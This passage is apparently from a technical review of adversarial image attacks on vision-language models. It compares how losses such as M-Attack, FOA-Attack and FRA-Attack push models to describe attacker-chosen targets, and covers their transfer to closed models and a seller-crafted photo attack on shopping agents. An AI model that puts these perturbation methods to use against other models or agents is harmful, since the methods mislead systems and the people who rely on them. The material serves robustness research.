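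The pseudocode leaves out the bars, which corrects the direction but makes the loss sensitive to the margin γ. It sets γ to 1 − β and replaces any negative loss with zero. At the clean image, the loss is zero unless the target's similarity to the original exceeds roughly 2β − 1, which is 0.4 for β = 0.7 and 0.8 for β = 0.9. Below this threshold, the gradient is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

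Given the averages Liang and colleagues measured, two unrelated fused embeddings should have a similarity of about 0.5, so most attacks with β = 0.9 would fail to start. Yet that setting gave a response similarity of 0.775 on ViECap, against 0.442 for clean images. The experiments probably used neither the printed formula nor the pseudocode, which also mistakenly encodes the image twice. A plain difference without bars or a cut-off would fit the results.

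#### What each part added

Xie and colleagues added the parts one at a time on UniDiffuser, starting from the ordinary picture target. The last column leaves out the half points included in their targeted success rate.

| Version | Response similarity | Targeted success | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture target | 0.700 | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| With fused embeddings | 0.713 | 90.6% | 82.5% |
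| With re-captioning | 0.738 | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| With the contrastive loss | 0.752 | 94.2% | 89.5% |

Re-captioning adds the most to response similarity, and the contrastive loss adds the most to success. In Chain of Attack, the last row comes closest to measuring the push by itself. Its gain of 4.8 percentage points in complete successes is respectable, given how little room for improvement remained after the earlier rows.

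But the choice of α affects the result more than any one part does. On the same victim, the full method's similarity ranges from 0.712 to 0.752 depending on α. Doubling the PGD steps from 50 to 100 raised it by 0.015, about as much as the contrastive loss did. All the rows also come from one victim and one order of adding the parts, and a part's measured effect may depend on which parts were added before it.

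Almost every attack on UniDiffuser already gets it to describe something other than the original image, so results on the other victim models add information that UniDiffuser's can't. The next table separates complete successes from answers that match neither the target nor the original. In each pair, the first number is for the picture target and the second is for the full method.

| Victim | Complete successes | Answers that match neither |
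|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 67.4% / 97.3% | 18.4% / 2.2% |
| SmallCap | 42.0% / 47.1% | 10.2% / 19.4% |
| UniDiffuser | 81.6% / 89.5% | 16.8% / 9.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.5% / 0.6% | 4.2% / 27.8% |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.3% / 0.3% | 6.6% / 24.0% |

On LLaVA-7B, Xie and colleagues report that targeted success rose from 2.6% to 14.5%. Almost all of this increase came from half points, because the full method made the model stop describing the original far more often but hardly ever made it describe the target. A push would have this effect on a victim model that the pull can't steer toward the target, but the fused target and the re-captioning changed at the same time, so the push may not be the cause. On ViECap, where the pull does work, the method turned most of the near misses into complete successes.

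The judge's instructions contain an error that may affect these counts. A reply gets a full point when it is "roughly similar to the actual generated text", which is the reply itself. The instructions should presumably name the target text instead. In the published examples, GPT-4 compared the reply with the target anyway.

### Mixing a caption with a picture

For embeddings of length 1, a weighted sum of an image-to-image loss and an image-to-text loss is also a single pull, toward the fused target αv + (1 − α)t, where v is the embedding of the target picture and t is the embedding of its caption. If v and t have a similarity of 0.3, an equal mixture has a similarity of 0.81 to each and lies in the modality gap between image and text embeddings. An equal mixture halves the weight on the picture's incidental details, such as its lighting, and on whatever distinguishes texts in general from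 images.

Xie and colleagues ran the full method with five values of α. The table gives the response similarity on each victim.

| Weight on the picture (α) | ViECap | SmallCap | UniDiffuser | LLaVA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.712 | 0.454 |
| 0.3 | 0.821 | 0.638 | 0.752 | 0.462 |
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.668 | 0.749 | 0.487 |
| 0.7 | 0.790 | 0.672 | 0.740 | 0.457 |
| 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.725 | 0.454 |

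The best weight on the picture is 0.1 for ViECap, 0.3 for UniDiffuser and 0.7 for SmallCap. A poor choice noticeably weakens the attack on SmallCap, where the similarity drops by 0.08 between α = 0.7 and α = 0.1. A weight of 0.5 gives a similarity within 0.02 of the best on all four victims, so it is a reasonable choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim.

On UniDiffuser, middle values of α beat both ends of the tested range, as one would expect if pictures and captions compensated for each other's faults. The proper comparison would be with a pure caption or a pure picture, using the same push and re-captioning, but the sweep doesn't include α = 0 or α = 1. The baselines use neither the push nor the re-captioning, so the mixture's advantage over them can't all be credited to mixing.

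Xie and colleagues report the best score for each victim in this sweep as the method's main result, and they say they chose such settings by grid search. An attacker could find the best α for a victim only by trying several values and reading the victim's replies, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. With α fixed at 0.5, the main result would fall from 0.823 to 0.806 on ViECap and barely change on the other victims, so the tuning accounts for little of the method's advantage over the baselines.

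The LLaVA-7B value at α = 0.5 looks doubtful. It is 0.025 above its nearest neighbour in a column where the other values differ by at most 0.008. The same five text-encoder scores, to the last digit, appear for GPT-4o in another of the paper's tables, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The reported success rates for the two models differ, so the error may not extend to them. But LLaVA-7B shouldn't count as evidence for an equal mixture.

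*GeoThreat* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that interpret satellite and aerial images, describes a newer mixed-target method called MPCAttack, which optimises combined visual and textual features. The rationale is that features from a single source are too uniform to transfer well.

### A grid that varies two settings at once

Xie and colleagues also tested four combinations of β and γ: 0.9 and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.6 and 0.4. The two settings always add up to 1, so a change in the scores could come from either, and we can't tell from these tests how much the push alone matters.

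The scores hardly change across the grid. Response similarity ranges from 0.763 to 0.775 on ViECap, 0.659 to 0.672 on SmallCap, 0.721 to 0.725 on UniDiffuser and 0.451 to 0.455 on LLaVA-7B. If the margin has no effect, as the printed formula implies, the grid tests only the weight β, and the results suggest that its value makes little difference between 0.6 and 0.9.

Xie and colleagues did not test β = 0, a pull alone, so we can't conclude from their results that the push makes little difference. With p = 0.4, the vector r − βc is about 36 degrees from the target at β = 0.6, the weakest push they tried, and about 52 degrees at β = 0.9. Their grid therefore covers 16 degrees and omits the first 36.

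### A direct test of the push

Wu, Shah and colleagues did run that comparison. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, studied AI agents that browse websites for a user, for example to find a product in an online shop. Their attacker is a seller who can alter only the photograph of their own product, with a budget of about 16 out of 255. The attack raises the image's similarity to a target text and lowers its similarity to a "negative text", with equal weight on both:

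maximise Σᵢ [ cos(zᵢ, tᵢ⁺) − cos(zᵢ, tᵢ⁻) ]

The sum runs over four CLIP encoders, and β is 1. The terms tᵢ⁺ and tᵢ⁻ are the embeddings of the target and negative texts, both of which the attacker writes by hand. To make a black phone pass for a white one, the attacker uses "a white cellphone" as the target text and "a black cellphone" as the negative text.

Wu and colleagues measured success by having GPT-4V caption the adversarial images and counting the captions equivalent to the target text. The rate was 71% with the negative text and 46% without it. This is the cleanest evidence that a push can help a targeted attack, because both versions use the same encoders and the same kind of target, and the attacker had no access to GPT-4V's internals.

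The comparison may understate the effect. Wu and colleagues list 13 target texts as examples, and four of them have no negative text, so for these the objective is only the pull. If the test contained a similar share, the gain of 25 percentage points is an average that includes images on which the two versions were identical. But they give no error margin, and a hand-written negative text may suit its image better than an automatic one would.

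They suggest that the negative text helps by moving the image away from its original meaning. The modality gap offers another explanation. Let m again be the average caption embedding, and let d⁺ and d⁻ be what distinguishes the target and negative texts from it. Subtracting one text from the other with equal weight cancels m:

(m + d⁺) − (m + d⁻) = d⁺ − d⁻

Moving the image toward text in general then does not improve the objective, so the attack uses its whole perturbation budget on what separates the target from the negative text. In the phone example, the word "cellphone" also largely cancels, leaving mostly the contrast between white and black. This does not weaken the attack, because the photograph already shows a phone.

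Subtracting the average caption m in place of the negative text would help distinguish the two explanations. If the gap is responsible, the attack should keep most of the gain. If the original meaning is responsible, only a text that describes the original should help. Nobody appears to have run this test. The answer matters for attacks with a picture as the target, because an image-to-image loss has no gap to cross and would benefit only from moving away from the original meaning.

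The same cancellation occurs in Chain of Attack, but it is weaker. Subtracting the fused original with β = 0.7 removes 70% of the component that all fused embeddings share, so the contrastive loss could also have helped for either reason.

A changed caption doesn't always change what an agent does. When GPT-4o captioned the images for its own use in the full web tasks, 38% of the captions contained the attacker's content, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of the tasks.

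### Distances in place of cosines

Contrastive-Adv, the loss that Jang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for attacks that repaint one object, combines a pull and a push on patch tokens. It uses distances:

minimise ‖z − r‖ − μ‖z − c‖

Here z, r and c are the full sets of patch tokens, without rescaling, of the adversarial image, the repainted picture and the original, and μ is 0.3. Jang and colleagues also randomly flip, rotate or resize the target and the original at every step, and rearrange the adversarial image's patch tokens to match.

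This loss looks like the cosine version but has a different optimum. By the triangle inequality, the distance from z to c is at most the distance from z to r plus the distance from r to c, so for any μ below 1 the loss is lowest exactly at z = r. The push changes the optimization path but not the optimum, whereas in the cosine version any positive β moves the optimum away from the target.

Squaring the distances would move the minimum again, to (r − μc) / (1 − μ). With μ = 0.3, this point lies beyond the target on the line from the original, 1.43 times as far from the original as the target is. Aiming past the target might help an attack that falls short of the minimum, but an attack that reaches the minimum would overshoot the target.

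When the target is a repainted version of the original, the push can also disturb patches outside the repainted area. The target and the original are nearly the same there, so the pull and the push oppose each other. If the norms cover all patches together, the gradient drives these patches away from the original until the image as a whole has moved 0.3 times its remaining distance to the target, and then draws them back. An attack that stops early can therefore leave damage in parts of the picture that the attacker meant to preserve.

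The results fit this. On questions whose answers should have stayed the same, adding Contrastive-Adv to the repainted picture worsened its average rank slightly, from 1.24 to 1.29. Jang and colleagues also attribute this difference to the push.

The gains are much larger on questions whose answers should change. The table gives the share of points against LLaVA 1.5, scored as in the comparison with the caption target. The middle column is for VMI-FGSM, which has no push. It is a variant of PGD that uses momentum and smooths each gradient with gradients from nearby images.

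| Budget (out of 255) | Pull alone | Pull with VMI-FGSM | Contrastive-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.3% | 40.9% | 45.7% |
| 8 | 50.5% | 56.3% | 64.9% |
| 16 | 62.5% | 67.1% | 76.8% |
| 32 | 66.9% | 72.9% | 77.2% |
| 64 | 68.3% | 71.9% | 79.4% |

Contrastive-Adv gains 14 percentage points over the plain pull at budgets of 8 and 16. It also beats the caption target at every budget, including 4.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the push, because the loss adds both the push and random transformations to the plain pull. Jang and colleagues don't report a run with μ = 0, which would keep the transformations and drop the push. The transformations alone could help a great deal. Each step compares the images in a different arrangement, so the perturbation has to work for all the arrangements and the attack is less likely to get stuck.

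The results for LLaVA 1.6 give some support to this second reading. At a budget of 16, the plain pull scored 48.9%, Contrastive-Adv 56.1% and VMI-FGSM 58.1%. VMI-FGSM, which uses a better optimiser and no push, did slightly better than Contrastive-Adv's push and transformations together, but it took about ten times as much computation. Combining the two methods raised the score to 61.9%, so their effects don't entirely overlap.

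### Pushing away from many texts

A fixed β needs a choice of weight and a choice of what to push away from. The softmax loss of Zheng and colleagues, in its targeted form, settles both automatically. Its gradient with respect to the image's embedding is proportional to

t − Σₖ qₖ tₖ

where t is the target text's embedding and the sum runs over all the other texts. The weights qₖ add up to 1 and are largest for the texts that the image currently resembles most.

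With a single other text, this is t minus that text, the direction Wu and colleagues use. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so on a single encoder the two attacks would take identical steps. With many texts, the total weight of the push is still 1 and the average caption embedding still cancels, but the push changes as the attack proceeds. At first it falls mostly on descriptions of the original. Once the image no longer matches those, it shifts to whichever wrong caption is now closest to the image, so the image is less likely to settle on something that is neither the original nor the target. That would address the main failure in Chain of Attack's LLaVA results.

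Attacks that change the picture and the caption together also use losses of this family. *Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models with Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses one contrastive loss between images and texts and another within each modality, intended to improve transfer. For models that write text, the obvious experiment would compare a pull alone, a fixed push and a softmax push on the same images, with the same optimiser and number of steps. So far, only Wu and colleagues have made a direct comparison, which covers the first two and uses only captions as targets.

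## Choosing which features to match, and transfer to closed models

The AttackVLM losses compare a single summary vector per image, computed on one surrogate. They almost never produce the target on commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested AttackVLM with a picture as the target on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, using a budget of 16/255, twice the usual. The attack succeeded on at most 2% of 100 image pairs.

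One reason these attacks can fail to transfer is that a summary vector has far fewer numbers than the picture has pixel values. A huge number of perturbations therefore lead to nearly the same vector, and PGD finds the ones that the surrogate encoder is most sensitive to. Let g be the surrogate's gradient and h the victim's. A small step of size α along the sign of g changes the victim's similarity to the target by about α hᵀ sign(g). If the two gradients are unrelated, the positive and negative terms in this product roughly cancel, and the victim's embedding hardly moves toward the target.

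When Li and colleagues compared ways of matching the two images, matching the whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogate models and the lowest success rate on the victim models.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that a single encoder's gradients can differ sharply between two overlapping crops of the same image. They kept the target fixed and compared the gradients in the region that both crops covered. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped below 80% of the crops' combined area. A vision transformer cuts its input along a fixed grid, so shifting the picture by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch. On a ResNet, which has no such grid, the gradient pattern stayed much the same. If a small shift changes a transformer's gradient this much, the gradient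 can't be expected to match that of another encoder with a different grid and different training.

The newer attacks require the perturbation to work on many crops, many patches, several layers or several encoders, which leaves fewer solutions that work on only one encoder.

### Matching random crops

M-Attack, the method that Li and colleagues introduced in March 2025, crops both images at random before comparing them:

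maximise E[ cos( f(T(x)), f(T′(y)) ) ] subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here T and T′ are random crops of the adversarial image x and the target picture y, each resized to the encoder's input size. E is the average over crops and three CLIP surrogates. The attack draws new crops at every step, so the perturbation has to produce features like the target's at many positions and scales.

M-Attack still compares summary vectors by cosine similarity, so it changes the inputs to the loss but not the loss itself. In its ablations, most attacks failed without any cropping. Removing only the target's crop made little difference, so the gain comes from cropping the adversarial image. Rotating or shifting the image instead of cropping it also worked reasonably well, but changing its colours did not. Using one surrogate instead of three lowered the success rate by about 40%.

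Crops can also be too small. When each crop covered 10% to 40% of the picture, the success rate fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5. A small crop may leave out the target picture's main object.

Cropping seems to help only when the surrogate and the victim differ. In tests by Wang and colleagues on open models with a budget of 8, M-Attack succeeded on 9.9% of images against BLIP-2 and 11.1% against LLaVA, while the plain picture target reached 82.8% and 61.0%. Those high rates, and settings that vary with encoder size, suggest that the surrogate was each victim's own encoder. On GPT-4o, with a budget of 16 and three surrogates, M-Attack succeeded on 47% of images and the picture target on none. Fitting one encoder closely helps against that encoder but hurts against others. The open-model tests used 100 steps, which may explain part of the gap there, since random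 crops take longer to converge.

### Averaging over crops

M-Attack uses one crop per step, so each step follows a very noisy gradient. M-Attack-V2, the 2026 successor from Zhao and colleagues, averages the gradients of K crops before it changes the image. They write the gradient for one crop as μ + ξ, where μ is the part that all crops share on average and ξ is the part peculiar to that crop. Averaging keeps μ. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient, they bound the variance of the average by

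σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

where ρ is the average correlation between the ξ of different crops. They interpret the second term as the useful direction that crops have in common, but μ already contains that direction. For crops drawn independently, the products of different ξ average to zero, so the variance is simply σ²/K. Four crops halve the typical size of the noise. In practice, the similarity between successive gradients rose from nearly zero in M-Attack to about 0.2.

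The second change concerns the target. Cropping the adversarial image gives the attack another view to improve, but cropping the target picture moves the goal, sometimes to a patch of background. M-Attack-V2 therefore crops the target only slightly and adds a few photographs that resemble it. With y₀ as the target's embedding and y₁ to y_P as those of the extra photographs, the attack raises, for each crop,

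cos(z, y₀) + (λ/P) Σₚ cos(z, yₚ)

where z is the embedding of the cropped adversarial image. For vectors of length 1 this is again a pull toward one vector, the weighted sum of the targets, as in the attack with several generated pictures.

M-Attack-V2 also uses momentum, carrying over part of the earlier gradients at each step. The ablation keeps the surrogates fixed, removes the other parts, and measures success rates on 100 pairs with a budget of 16.

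| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58% | 68% |
| One crop per step | 44% | 57% |
| One crop, no extra photographs | 32% | 49% |
| No momentum | 46% | 70% |

Together, averaging over crops and adding photographs account for 26 points on one model and 19 on the other. The smaller differences are less certain, because with 100 pairs a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. In the paper's main comparison, the full method scored 60% on Astra and 76% on Luna with the same stated budget and number of steps, so repeating the test can change a rate by as much as removing a component does.

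### Matching groups of patches

FOA-Attack (2025) keeps the comparison of summary vectors and adds a comparison of patch tokens. VEAttack pushes patch tokens away from their clean values because the language model reads them; FOA-Attack pulls them toward a target. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe the original method and extend it. ("MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model.) In simplified form, the loss to be minimised is

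1 − cos(z, r) + λ Σ Cₐᵦ πₐᵦ

The first part is the usual picture target, with z and r as the two summary vectors. For the second part, the attack sorts each image's patch tokens into clusters and takes the centre of each. Cₐᵦ is the cosine distance between the centres of cluster a in the adversarial image and cluster b in the target. The weights πₐᵦ set how much of one cluster to match with the other. The attack chooses them by optimal transport, which matches everything in one set with everything in the other at the smallest total weighted distance.

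Suppose the adversarial and target images each have two clusters of equal weight, and the target's are a lamp and a wall. The adversarial image's first cluster is at distance 0.2 from the lamp and 0.8 from the wall, and its second is 0.7 from the lamp and 0.3 from the wall. The optimal plan pairs the first cluster with the lamp and the second with the wall, for an average distance of (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the opposite pairing. The gradient then reduces the distances within the chosen pairs. The lamp can appear anywhere in the adversarial image, unlike in attacks that match each patch with the target patch at the same position.

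Optimal transport of this kind must match every cluster with something. If the target picture contains sky and the adversarial image has nothing like it, the sky has to be matched with some other cluster, and the attack then increases a similarity that may exist only in the surrogate. Jia and colleagues therefore relax this requirement for clusters without a good match. They also vary the brightness and white balance of the adversarial image during the attack. Like FOA-Attack, the extended attack adjusts the weight given to each surrogate as it runs, giving more weight to those whose similarity has recently risen faster.

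Li and colleagues found with M-Attack that colour changes transfer badly when used in place of crops. Here, the brightness and colour changes are added to an attack that already matches local features, so the two results need not conflict.

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues reported that the extended attack, IAU-FOA, consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models. The closed models they address are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The extension changes both the matching and the augmentation, so its lead can't be credited to the matching alone.

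Zhao and colleagues independently compared the original FOA-Attack with M-Attack on 1,000 pairs. FOA-Attack led by 4 to 8 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but trailed by 8 on GPT-6 Luna. Matching patches may therefore help a little on most models. However, FOA-Attack also varies its surrogate weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patch loss either.

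### Matching frequencies

According to Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, crops and cluster centres mostly repeat what the summary vector already contains, because neighbouring patches have similar vectors. Their FRA-Attack, from May 2026, treats the list of patch tokens e₀ to e_{P−1} as a signal and applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation that JPEG compression applies to pixels:

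Fₖ = Σₙ eₙ cos[ (π/P)(n + ½)k ]

For k = 0 the cosine is always 1, so F₀ is the sum of all the patch tokens and doesn't measure how they differ. As k grows, the cosine changes sign more often, and Fₖ measures differences between patches that are closer together in the list. FRA-Attack drops the Fₖ with low k, keeps the strongest of the rest, and matches them to the target's by optimal transport. The loss has a separate term for the summary vector.

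The main effect may be to remove the average patch. The MABA attack subtracts the average patch vector and then shrinks what remains, whereas FRA-Attack makes what remains resemble the target's.

"High frequency" is also only loosely related to fine detail here, because the formula runs through the patches in a single list, presumably row by row. Two equally coarse shapes can therefore have different frequencies, depending on their direction. On a 14 by 14 grid, an object that fills a broad vertical strip switches on and off once per row, so much of its signal is near k = 28 out of 196. For a broad horizontal band, the signal is near k = 2.

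A second component leaves the loss unchanged but weakens the fine-grained part of the pixel gradient before each update. Yuan and colleagues regard this part as more specific to the surrogate. Taking the sign of the result restores some of it, because the sign changes abruptly wherever the gradient crosses zero.

With 1,000 pairs, a budget of 16 and three CLIP surrogates, Yuan and colleagues report that FRA-Attack beats M-Attack-V2 by 10.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.3% on Claude Opus 4.6, with smaller gains on OpenAI's and Google's models. These figures reflect both the new loss and the gradient filter. Yuan and colleagues also removed M-Attack-V2's extra photographs so that every attack had a single target picture. In the M-Attack-V2 ablation, removing the photographs after the averaging over crops lowered performance by 12 and 8 points. That ablation used different victim models, but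 the effect of removing the photographs could be about as large as FRA-Attack's lead.

### Matching intermediate layers

SGHA-Attack (Wang and colleagues, February 2026) uses several generated pictures and compares features inside the encoder. At each of three layers in the second half of the network, it pulls the class token toward the target's class token and the average patch token toward the target's average. Another term uses CLIP's projections to compare the class token at those layers with the caption's features at the same depth in the text encoder. The full loss is a weighted sum of these terms and the ordinary image-to-text loss.

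The ablation starts from the image-to-text loss and adds the terms separately. It uses 1,000 pairs, a budget of 8 and no cropping. The table gives targeted success.

| Terms in the loss | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Caption and several pictures | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Caption and intermediate image features | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Caption and intermediate text features | 78.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
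| All terms | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

This comparison separates the effect of the alignment loss from that of augmentation better than any of the others, and the intermediate image features contribute the most. On LLaVA, this is most likely because the loss includes patch tokens from a layer close to the one whose output its language model takes as input.

Using several pictures helps less than it appears from the table. A single picture without a caption reached 72.1% on UniDiffuser, 82.8% on BLIP-2 and 61.0% on LLaVA. Using several pictures and a caption added 11.1, 0.5 and 5.1 points, respectively. Wang and colleagues weight the pictures by their similarity to the caption, but at the temperature they chose, two pictures whose similarities differ by 0.1 get weights that differ by only 2%, so the target is practically a plain average.

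If the surrogates in these tests were the victims' own encoders, the ablation measures white-box strength more than transfer. The tests on closed models are more informative about transfer. In those tests, Wang and colleagues added their terms to M-Attack's framework, with three CLIP surrogates, a budget of 16 and 100 pairs. Compared with M-Attack alone, targeted success rose from 47% to 79% on GPT-4o, from 45% to 67% on Gemini 2.0 and from 7% to 26% on Claude 3.5. Since the framework stayed the same, most of the gain should come from the new terms, though it can't be attributed to any one of them.

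### Matching through the projector

Cao and colleagues' main proposal, published in August 2025, is to compare the output vectors of a Q-Former instead of the encoder's features. A Q-Former is a small network that connects the encoder to the language model in some vision-language models, using a fixed set of learned query vectors to collect information from the patch tokens. Changes in the patch tokens that the queries don't pick up don't affect the loss, so the attack concentrates on content that at least one projector passes on.

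This is consistent with the earlier finding that the picture target beats the caption target even when the attacker has the victim's own encoder, since the rest of the model also affects the result. But the remedy can itself overfit to the features that a Q-Former's queries select. LLaVA makes no such selection, because it maps every patch token through a simple projector. The attack should transfer best when the victim's projector passes on information similar to the Q-Former's. A fair test would keep the encoder, crops and target picture fixed and compare the vectors before and after the Q-Former.

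### The choice of surrogates

The number and choice of surrogates can matter as much as the loss. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with different sets of encoders, leaving everything else unchanged. Adding an image-only encoder and a small vision-language model to four CLIP encoders raised the attack's success rate on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points.

They also did the reverse, running M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, a 2026 method that combines visual and textual features, on the same surrogates. With MPCAttack's surrogates, M-Attack-V2 led by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. Better matching and better surrogates therefore both help, but success rates on the three easier models are too high to show a difference.

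A larger set of encoders isn't always better. In the M-Attack experiments, replacing a CLIP model with BLIP-2 raised success on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but lowered it on Claude 3.5. Removing the only encoder with 32-pixel patches cut success from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. This may be because Claude's encoder responded to coarser structure, but its design is not public.

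Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer between patch sizes is the hardest kind, and choose encoders with varied patch sizes. Their measurements support this mainly for 32-pixel patches. When tested on an encoder with 32-pixel patches, images computed on the other 32-pixel encoder had a similarity to the target of 0.49 to 0.58, while images computed on all other encoders had 0.21 to 0.39. Images transferred between encoders with 16-pixel patches showed no comparable advantage.

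X-Transfer, a 2025 attack on CLIP models, selects surrogates as it runs, repeatedly picking a small subset from a large pool of encoders. This exposes the perturbation to many models without running all of them at every step. The selection method is independent of the loss, so in principle it could be combined with any of the objectives above.

### Success rates on closed models

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, testing several attacks on 1,000 image pairs with a budget of 16 and a single judge. Their rates are from 2026.

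| Victim | AttackVLM | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 28% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 26% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 72% | 78% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 4% | 87% | 91% | 97% |

On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 reached 97%, FOA-Attack 87% and M-Attack 85%, but on only 100 pairs. With the extra surrogates, M-Attack-V2 reached 73% on Astra, 75% on Sol and 83% on Luna, also on 100 pairs.

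A success here means that the model's reply was related to the target, and often no more than that. Replies in the same tests were also scored against a short list of keywords for each target picture's main content. Under M-Attack-V2, the replies contained every keyword for 17% or 18% of the pairs on the GPT-6 models and 51% on Grok 4.7.

Newer models can be easier or harder to attack than older ones. On 100 pairs, M-Attack's success rate was 95% on GPT-4o, 98% on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and 40% on GPT-6 Astra. On Claude, it rose from 29% on version 3.5 and 37% on 3.7 to 85% on Sonnet 5.5. The judge changed between the older and newer tests, but that probably doesn't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions for the two families. Changes to the models' vision components are a more likely cause.

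More reasoning has done little to stop these attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of pairs against GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning takes place in text, after the vision component has misread the picture. OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected odd-looking areas and zoomed in on them, but its final answer still followed the target.

Success also depends on the perturbation budget, and the changes are sometimes visible. Zhao and colleagues asked people to look for altered images. At a budget of 16, participants flagged 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images and 2% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they flagged 27% and 7%. Reducing the budget from 16 to 8 lowered success from 94% to 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 68% to 44% on Astra, but barely changed it on Grok 4.7. At a budget of 4, no attack exceeded 20% success on any GPT-6 model,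 while M-Attack-V2 still reached 57% on Grok.

### Why 11.4% and 95% can't be lined up

Chain of Attack reports a success rate of 11.4% on GPT-4o, and M-Attack reports 95%. The two tests differ in almost every respect, so these rates don't establish that M-Attack is eight times as effective. A third test, Wang and colleagues' rerun of M-Attack, helps to show the differences.

| | Chain of Attack | M-Attack | M-Attack, rerun by Wang and colleagues |
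|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (out of 255) | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Optimisation steps | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Surrogates | One CLIP encoder | Three CLIP encoders | Three CLIP encoders |
| Target | Caption and generated picture | Photograph | Caption and generated picture |
| What the judge compares with the reply | The target caption | The victim's description of the target photograph | The target caption |
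| Success on GPT-4o | 11.4% | 95% | 47% |

The budget explains only a little of the gap. In Li and colleagues' own tests, M-Attack still succeeded 82% of the time with a budget of 8.

The judge matters more, because the success rate depends heavily on the threshold applied to its scores. For M-Attack, a language model rates the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counts as a success. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions. Using the same GPT-4o replies for 1,000 images, Li and colleagues report success rates of 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5, 39.9% at 0.7, 23.4% at 0.8 and 5.6% at 0.9. FRA-Attack's tests use 0.5, which alone would have lowered M-Attack's rate here by about 25 points.

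Chain of Attack's judge compares the reply with a fixed caption, which is harder to match than a description by the same model. But it also gives half a point to replies that fit neither the original nor the target. These half points made up nearly all of the targeted rate on LLaVA, and the same may be true of the 11.4% on GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues reran M-Attack with its original budget, steps and number of surrogates, but with caption targets and a different judge. Its rate was about half the original. When they also reduced the budget to 8 and the steps to 100, close to Chain of Attack's setting, the rate fell to 4%. So under roughly similar conditions, M-Attack scored below the 11.4% that it reportedly beats eightfold.

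This doesn't make Chain of Attack the better attack, because Wang and colleagues may not have scored success on the same scale as Xie and colleagues. They say they follow the same scoring, but they can't have given half points in the same way. In the run with 4% targeted success, 32% of the replies no longer fitted the original image, and half points for those would have produced a score of at least 16%. Wang and colleagues' judge also scored the plain picture target on UniDiffuser at 72%, against 90% in Xie and colleagues' tests, though the average response similarity was almost identical.

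A rerun can also put an attack at a disadvantage that isn't visible in its success rate. SGHA-Attack reached 79% on GPT-4o in a version built into M-Attack's framework. Zhao and colleagues ran its objective from the public code without that framework, and used the target photograph in place of the generated pictures, which had not been released. Their version succeeded between 1% and 4% of the time on six newer commercial models.

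The success rate also depends on the clean images. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 67% of the time with ordinary photographs, 73% with aerial views and 83% with chest X-rays. A model name such as GPT-4o can also cover several versions, because providers update the systems behind it. Li and colleagues reported 95% success on 100 pairs and 86.8% on 1,000 pairs, both for a model named GPT-4o.

Comparisons between attacks are safest within the same test, with the same pairs, victims, judge and surrogates. On closed models, M-Attack beats matching a single-vector picture target by a wide margin, in its own tests and in those of two later papers. The order among FOA-Attack, SGHA-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and FRA-Attack is much less settled, since each leads mainly in the tests from the paper that proposed it.

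### Captions and push terms in the newer attacks

M-Attack, M-Attack-V2, FOA-Attack, IAU-FOA and FRA-Attack all use target images and no caption in the loss. SGHA-Attack keeps a caption target and adds a second one at the intermediate layers. Its ablation never removes the original caption term, so it doesn't show whether the caption still helps once the target images and intermediate features are included. With everything else in place, adding the second caption term changes the success rate by only 0.6 points on UniDiffuser, −1.0 on BLIP-2 and 0.2 on LLaVA.

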